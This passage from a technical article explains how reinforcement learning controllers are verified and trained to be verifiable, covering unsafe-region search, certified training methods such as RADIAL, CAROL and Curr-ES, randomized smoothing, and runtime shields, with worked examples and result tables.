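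Most methods therefore find only part of the set or accept a small error. The table shows some of the results Marzari and colleagues collected. PREMAP's regions contain only unsafe inputs, while RF-ProVe uses random samples and its regions may include some safe inputs.

| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
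| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar landing | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Finding 90% of the unsafe region 500 times faster is a worthwhile trade-off for debugging. Developers can collect more training data in the region they find, or add a backup controller that takes over before the policy reaches it. But the search does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe, because they include the 10% it missed.

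The size of an unsafe region also does not determine the probability of failure, because a policy may spend much of its time in a tiny part of the input space and never visit most of the rest.

### What verifiers cannot yet handle

Most verification tools expect a network that maps one fixed-size input to one output. A policy with memory also depends on its past observations, which it stores in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Marzari and colleagues explain that a verifier can bound these numbers, but the bounds usually include combinations that no real history could produce. The verifier may then report failures that cannot happen. This problem affects some of the most capable policies, such as the one that turned a Rubik's Cube.

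Transformers, the networks behind language models, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply and normalize quantities that all depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU, and because they can process histories of any length. The competition's dedicated transformer problems use image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters and at most three layers. Their designers simplified the networks further to make verification feasible and limited the change in each pixel to 1/255. The smallest language models trained with LILO have about 14,000 times as many parameters.

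The number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Verifying each agent separately takes less computation, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when this is enough to guarantee that the whole group is safe. For example, two cars may each follow a safe rule and still block each other. GIGAFLOW's training traffic had up to 150 road users, making it far larger than the closed-loop problems in the table above.

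Unknown dynamics may be the most serious obstacle for robots. A closed-loop proof needs exact equations for the environment, or at least approximate ones with limits on their error. If the floor is more slippery than those limits allow, the proof no longer applies. Wider limits make the proof more likely to apply but harder to find, because the sets of possible states grow faster. Designers face the same tradeoff when they choose the uncertainty set of a robust MDP or the ranges for domain randomization.

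Long episodes with rare failures are also hard to verify, because worst-case bounds become too loose over many steps and random tests need billions of trials. Statistical methods for closed-loop behaviour are a compromise that bounds the probability of failure rather than proving failure impossible.

### A missing proof or a missing specification?

Policies can lack a proof because verifiers are too slow or because nobody has written down exactly what to prove, and faster verifiers help only with the first problem.

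The attacks on KataGo are an example of a missing proof. The rules of Go are exact, so "never lose from a position that is already won" is a precise requirement, but there are far too many positions to check. A browser agent's requirement is hard even to state, because "do what the user wants and ignore malicious instructions" has no agreed mathematical form. Developers can specify parts of it, such as where an account number may come from, but an agent could follow that rule and still pay the wrong bill.

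Both problems occur in an emergency braking system that Akinwande and colleagues studied. The requirement is simply that the car stop before its distance to an obstacle reaches zero. But the policy receives camera images, and no formula describes every image a camera might record at a given distance. The designers therefore used a generative network that produces an image from the distance and four other numbers. A proof covers only the images this network can produce, which may not include fog or a dirty lens. Even for the images it can produce, an earlier method could neither prove safety nor find a failure in 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed.

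Manganaris and colleagues note that specifications become harder to write as systems become harder to model. One proposed solution is to infer them from demonstrations or from descriptions in ordinary language. But there are enormously many possible specifications, and recorded behaviour does little to narrow them down. An inferred specification can also be wrong, and a verifier would then prove only that the policy meets the wrong specification.

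Language problems in the 2026 competition show how much the choice of specification matters. Some use small networks that recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Their designers reworded each question in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. A verifier can often prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. However, a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

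## Can a policy be trained so that it can be verified?

A verifier often fails to prove that a safe policy is safe because its bounds are too loose. Some networks give tighter bounds than others, so researchers have changed training to produce networks that are easier to verify. The resulting certificates cover either a single decision or a whole episode. Some hold for every allowed disturbance, while others only limit the probability of failure.

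### Training on calculated bounds

RADIAL, from 2021, makes bound propagation part of the training loss. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, calculate a range for each network output that covers all observations within ε of the true one. They then minimize

loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss)

where κ sets the balance between normal and robust performance. For policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value, the robust loss adds up a penalty for every alternative to the chosen action:

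penalty = gap · max( 0, highest possible value of the alternative − lowest possible value of the chosen action + gap/2 )

The gap is the difference between the two actions' estimated values without an attack. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 and its range is 8 to 12. A poor alternative worth 6, with a range of 4 to 9, gets a penalty of 4 × (9 − 8 + 2) = 12. An alternative worth 9.8, with a range of 7.8 to 11.8, gets only 0.2 × (11.8 − 8 + 0.1) = 0.78, because switching to it would lose almost no value.

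Oikarinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks on four Atari games with ε = 1/255. For 89% to almost 100% of decisions, depending on the game, the bounds proved that no allowed change could alter the action. For ordinary networks, the bounds proved this for no decisions. These proofs need no model of the game, but each covers only one decision in a state that came up during testing. The researchers avoid the common term "certified defense" because the method gives no certificate for unseen data.

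A high share of proven decisions is also a poor predictor of robustness to stronger attacks. In Pong, the share was 100% for a policy trained with the 2020 penalty and 89% for one trained with RADIAL. When the attack was five times as strong as in training, the first policy scored −19.75, while the RADIAL policy still got the maximum score of 21.

Bounding the return of a whole game requires following every action sequence that the bounds allow, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. The researchers did this only for the first 80 frames of Freeway. Their faster test follows only the worst action that the bounds allow at each step, but at some attack strengths it overestimated the worst-case result in three of 40 episodes, so it can't guarantee a policy's worst-case return.

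### CAROL: a bound on the return

Bounding the return requires a model of the environment in addition to the policy. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri train a neural network to predict the next state, then pass ranges of values through this model and the policy in turn. Their method, CAROL, aims to prove that no adversary within the budget can lower the expected return by more than a set amount.

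One of their examples has a single state variable, which starts at 1. The policy's action equals the state it observes, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The reward at each step is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages zero. Leaving out the noise, the ranges over two steps are:

| | True state | Observed state and action | Reward |
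|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Step 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total lies between 4 and 8, so the expected return is at least 4 under any allowed attack, compared with 6 without an attack. The sequence of ranges is the certificate, because a program can recheck each step.

During training, CAROL calculates the lower bound and penalizes the policy if the bound falls too far below the normal reward. It raises ε gradually from almost zero, as the curricula for corrupted observations do. Each training step takes about twice as long as with the underlying algorithm.

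The learned model is the weak point of the guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case return ≥ calculated bound − √( variance / (δN) ) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C

Here the variance is the bound's variance across N sampled rollouts, T is the number of steps, and δ_E is the chance that the model's error exceeds its assumed limit at a given step. C is a correction that grows with T. In the experiments δ_E was 10%, so the factor in front of C also grows, from 0.65 after 10 steps to 0.88 after 20. The published results are the calculated bounds before these deductions. The experiments also measured the model's error only in states that random policies visited, although the theorem requires the limit to hold for every state and action.

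Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four MuJoCo robots, using standard policy and model networks from an existing library. They trained with ε between 0.05 and 0.075 but calculated the certificates at ε = 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Even at this smaller ε, CAROL could not give a good bound on Ant over 10 steps or on HalfCheetah over 20, whereas a full episode normally lasts 1,000 steps. Its bounds were still better than those for policies trained with RADIAL or the 2020 penalty.

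The policies also did well against an ordinary attack at the full training budget. On Ant, CAROL's return fell from 5,697 to 5,362, while the underlying algorithm's fell from 4,052 to 406. On Walker2d, the 2020 penalty did better than CAROL.

### Passing whole sets through the network

CAROL's ranges are loose because they don't record how quantities depend on each other. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes instead. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

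c + g₁β₁ + g₂β₂ + …

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed directions, and each β can be anything from −1 to 1. Two quantities that depend on the same uncertain input share the same β. In the earlier vehicle example, the position x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5β, and the movement −0.5x becomes −0.25 − 0.25β. Their sum is 0.25 + 0.25β, which is exactly the true range of 0 to 0.5. Separate ranges gave −0.5 to 1.

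At each training step, the method uses a zonotope to enclose all observations within ε of the true state and passes it through the policy network, which gives a set containing every action that an attack could cause. The loss trains the centre of this set towards higher return, as usual, but also penalizes the logarithm of the set's width, which pulls the actions for all the possible observations closer together.

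The test policies had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. After training, the researchers used the reachability tool CORA to calculate a lower bound on a whole episode's return that holds for every observation error up to ε. This calculation requires the exact equations of motion and limits on all other uncertainties. The policies remained verifiable at perturbations up to nine times as large as the limit for policies trained with other methods.

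Three kinds of ordinary adversarial training helped against the attacks used in training but did not raise the verified bound above that of standard training. A policy can therefore withstand every attack in a test and still be no easier to verify. Training on whole sets improves the bound directly.

Nor was the benefit specific to one verifier. On a task where a vehicle must steer around an obstacle, all four tools verified the set-trained policy, and only two verified the ordinary one:

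| Verification tool | Ordinary policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.5 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.1 s | 20.7 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 4.5 s |
| NNV | no proof | 1,903.2 s |

The faster version of the method, which passes sets through the policy but not the critic, took less than twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning. But its policies were more cautious, and a drone that moved only up and down took longer to reach its target height than with ordinary training. Wendl and colleagues stress that training alone guarantees nothing, so a verifier must still check each finished policy. They could not do this for Hopper because existing verification tools don't support MuJoCo's complex physics.

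### Returning counterexamples to training

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch et al., 2026) uses a verifier to find cases where the policy is unsafe, then uses these counterexamples as corrections during training. The verifier acts as the expert does in imitation learning, correcting the policy when it goes wrong. The paper tests this method on Frozen Lake, where the policy must cross a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where it must push boxes to marked squares. Success rates rose, and training needed up to 70% fewer episodes.

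Faster learning of this kind is not a proof of safety. To get a proof, training has to continue until a complete verifier finds no counterexample at all. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes such a loop. It trains the policy together with a second network, a certificate that combines the roles of a Lyapunov function and a barrier function:

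1. Train both networks until neither breaks a condition at any training point.
2. Use the verifier Marabou to search the whole region for a point where a condition fails.
3. If Marabou finds one, add several points near it to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If no such point exists, stop.

Adding nearby points helps the networks correct a whole neighbourhood instead of memorizing one point. When the loop stops, the result is a proof for every state in the region, which is stronger than a bound on sampled episodes. But the loop may never stop, because correcting one violation may cause another. Each round also requires fully verifying both networks and the system's equations, so the limits on network size and number of state variables apply here too.

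### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids most of these size limits because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the observation many times and averages the network's outputs. A small attack shifts the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, so the average cannot change much.

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) apply this to policies that choose among a fixed list of actions. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the smoothed value of the best action and p₂ that of the runner-up, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action stays the same for any attack of length up to

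r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length here is the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the largest change to any one number. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.8 and 0.6, r is about 0.029. More noise makes the average smoother but can also bring the two values closer together. If doubling σ changed them to 0.72 and 0.66, r would fall to 0.017.

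CROP also calculates lower bounds on the return over a fixed number of steps. One version adds noise throughout the episode and bounds the average or a percentile of the return. Another searches the action sequences that an attack could cause, which gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. Yang and colleagues note that CROP mainly suits discrete actions and assumes a deterministic environment.

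Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine existing training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, a motorway simulation and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. RADIAL had the best certificates on Freeway. In Pong, some moments were much easier to certify than others, in a repeating pattern. The certificates apply to the smoothed policy, so the designer has to use that policy, which runs the network many times for each decision. The smoothed policy's average comes from random samples, so each certificate holds only at a stated confidence.

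Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend smoothing to exponential utility, which gives more weight to bad returns:

utility = (1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ] ≈ average return + (β/2) · variance

A more negative β means more aversion to risk. The bound on this utility comes from limiting how far an attack can change the distribution of noisy observations. With σ = 0.05 and an attack of size 0.05, the probability of any outcome can change by at most 38 percentage points, so a landing that succeeds 90% of the time would still succeed at least 52% of the time. For an attack of size 0.1, the guarantee drops to 22%.

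This calculation assumes the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that its effects last for the rest of the episode, but a sensor fault may corrupt every reading. Their bounds hold with 99% confidence.

They also found that risk-averse training can raise the certified bound, even when the bound is on the ordinary average return. In a lunar-landing game, the bound improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Their machine-maintenance example suggests why. A repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, so a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier. A badly worn machine is then far above the repair threshold, so a small error in measuring its wear is less likely to change the decision. But a policy that is too cautious pays for repairs it doesn't need.

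### Curr-ES: a curriculum with a check at every stage

Most of these methods fix the conditions in advance. Curr-ES expands them, but only after the policy has passed a statistical check. It builds on a training loop from *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) that trains a policy on a set of scenarios, tests it on new ones, and adds any failures to the training set. That loop produced a controller for a simulated humanoid with a verified return of at least 12,240. The paper describes this humanoid as never falling, although the certificate only gives an upper bound on the probability of a fall.

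Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, added the curriculum. A scenario here is a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances. Training goes as follows:

1. Approximate the system with linear equations and calculate a simple linear controller for it. A Lyapunov function gives an ellipsoid of starting states in which this controller is provably stable, as long as the approximation holds.
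2. Choose a representative set of scenarios that start in the ellipsoid, and train a neural network on the ones it handles worst.
3. When the network is safe in the whole training set, test it on new random scenarios. It fails if it breaks a safety limit or if its return falls too far below the worst return in training.
4. Add any failures to the training set, train again, and restart the test from zero.
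5. If the test finds no failure, save the policy and stretch the ellipsoid along one axis.
6. If training cannot produce a policy that passes in the larger region, return to the last one that did, and stop stretching that axis. Finish when no axis can grow any further.

Training uses an evolution strategy instead of the gradient-based reinforcement learning in most of the methods above. It makes pairs of slightly altered networks by adding a random change to the parameters for one and subtracting the same change for the other. It runs them all and moves the parameters towards the networks that did better. This needs only a score for each episode, so the simulator can be a black box, but it takes far more simulation than gradient-based training.

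The check uses ε = δ = 1%, where ε is again a failure rate. If a policy passes, it fails in at most 1% of scenarios, with 99% confidence. By the formula for random tests, this takes 459 scenarios without a failure.

### How far did the safe regions grow?

With Curr-ES, the final region had 6.14 times the volume of the starting region for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, and 224.04 times the volume for a drone, which has twelve. The average axis became about 57% longer in both cases (1.57⁴ ≈ 6.1 and 1.57¹² ≈ 224), so the drone's ratio is larger because its region has more dimensions.

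The comparison policies used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with domain randomization. Three of them also had a safety measure: a reward based on a Lyapunov function, a penalty for breaking safety limits, or a learned correction to the linear controller. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each policy broke a safety limit.

| Policy | Cart, starting region | Cart, final region | Drone, starting region | Drone, final region |
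|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC, Lyapunov reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC, safety penalty | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC, correction to linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

An entry of 0% means the check found no failure, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The worst returns differed even more than the failure rates. In the final cart region, the lowest return was 448 for Curr-ES and below 10 for every SAC policy, although training had converged for all of them.

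However, Curr-ES used much more computation. Its training took about 2,460 processor-core hours for the cart and 14,330 for the drone, while SAC took about 4 and 10 hours on a single, faster core. The SAC policies also were not trained on the failures that the check found. The comparison therefore does not show whether the curriculum, training on those failures, the evolution strategy or the extra computation made the difference.

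### Did the policies work on hardware?

The researchers tested only policies with a certificate on real equipment: ordinary Curr-ES, Curr-ES trained with sensor and motor noise, and the linear controller. The cart started 10, 20 or 28 cm from its target, with or without a strong fan blowing at it. The version trained with noise had the highest return in all six conditions. From 10 cm without the fan, it settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 15.4 for ordinary Curr-ES and 19.1 for the linear controller.

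The drone flew between set points in an indoor cage. With the fan on, the linear controller failed, but both versions of Curr-ES completed the course. The version trained with noise followed the course most closely, while ordinary Curr-ES was faster but less steady.

Curcio and colleagues also compared these policies with ones saved after the first stage of the curriculum, which had passed the check only in the starting region. The early cart policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the system, and neither early drone policy completed the course in a more realistic simulator. They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and can show in advance whether a policy is ready for hardware. But the later policies had also trained for longer, and the evidence comes from only two systems. The early failures show that a policy can pass the statistical check in one simulator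 and fail outside it.

### What the Curr-ES certificate covers

The certificate bounds the failure rate over random starting states and disturbances in the simulator, for a fixed number of time steps. It does not cover the fan, errors in the simulated physics, what happens after the last step, or an adversary that chooses the worst scenario. A 1% limit is also weak for a machine in regular use, since a drone that makes 100 flights a day could fail once a day and still meet it.

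Enlarging the region can even hide failures in the part that matters most. The drone's starting region makes up only 0.45% of the final one, so a policy could fail from every state in the starting region and still meet the 1% limit over the whole. The final policy's certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only initial states drawn uniformly from the whole final region. The table's 0% for the starting region may belong to the first-stage policy rather than the final one, because the drone's worst return was lower there (448) than in the final region (460), which contains the starting region.

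Curr-ES keeps training and checking until a policy passes. This weakens the stated confidence, because each check has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy whose failure rate is above the limit. The paper describes no correction for this, but the effect is probably small, since a policy that fails in 2% of scenarios would pass only about one check in 10,000.

The method has no stated limit on network size, and the paper doesn't give the size of its own networks. The check needs only simulated episodes, so it could in principle work with gradient-based reinforcement learning, an adversary or a much larger policy, but the paper doesn't test any of these. Like Curr-ES, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) combines generated scenarios with a probabilistic guarantee.

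### Runtime shields

A runtime shield checks each action before the machine carries it out, but leaves the network itself unverified. If an action could lead to an unsafe state, the shield blocks it or replaces it with a safe action. The policy can be any size because the shield checks only its output.

Suppose a vehicle must stay between positions −1 and 1. Its next position is x + a + w, where a is the policy's action and w is a gust of at most 0.1 in either direction. At x = 0.8, the policy chooses a = 0.3, which could take the vehicle to 1.2. The shield calculates that any action from −1.7 to 0.1 is safe, so it replaces the policy's 0.3 with 0.1.

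Looking one step ahead is enough here because the vehicle can stop at once. A car needs time to stop, so its shield has to keep it inside a robust invariant set, which a barrier function can define. If the barrier function is a neural network, a verifier has to check it first. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods move the work of verification elsewhere instead of removing it. They add that most demonstrations of shields have used small tasks with discrete states and actions.

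Shields also have drawbacks while the machine is running. A controller that acts 50 times a second, like those in the Curr-ES experiments, has 20 milliseconds to run both the policy and the shield at each step. If the shield overestimates the danger, it blocks useful actions, and a policy that keeps choosing blocked actions may make no progress towards its goal. Training with the shield switched on can reduce this problem, but the policy may then depend on the shield for its safety.

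The shield also needs an accurate reading of the machine's state. In the example, if the sensor read x = 0.7 when the true value was 0.8, the shield would allow an action of 0.2, and a gust could then push the vehicle to 1.1. If the sensor error has a known limit, the shield can compensate by leaving a wider margin. With readings that may be wrong by up to 0.1, the largest action it can allow at a reading of 0.8 is 0, even when the reading is correct.
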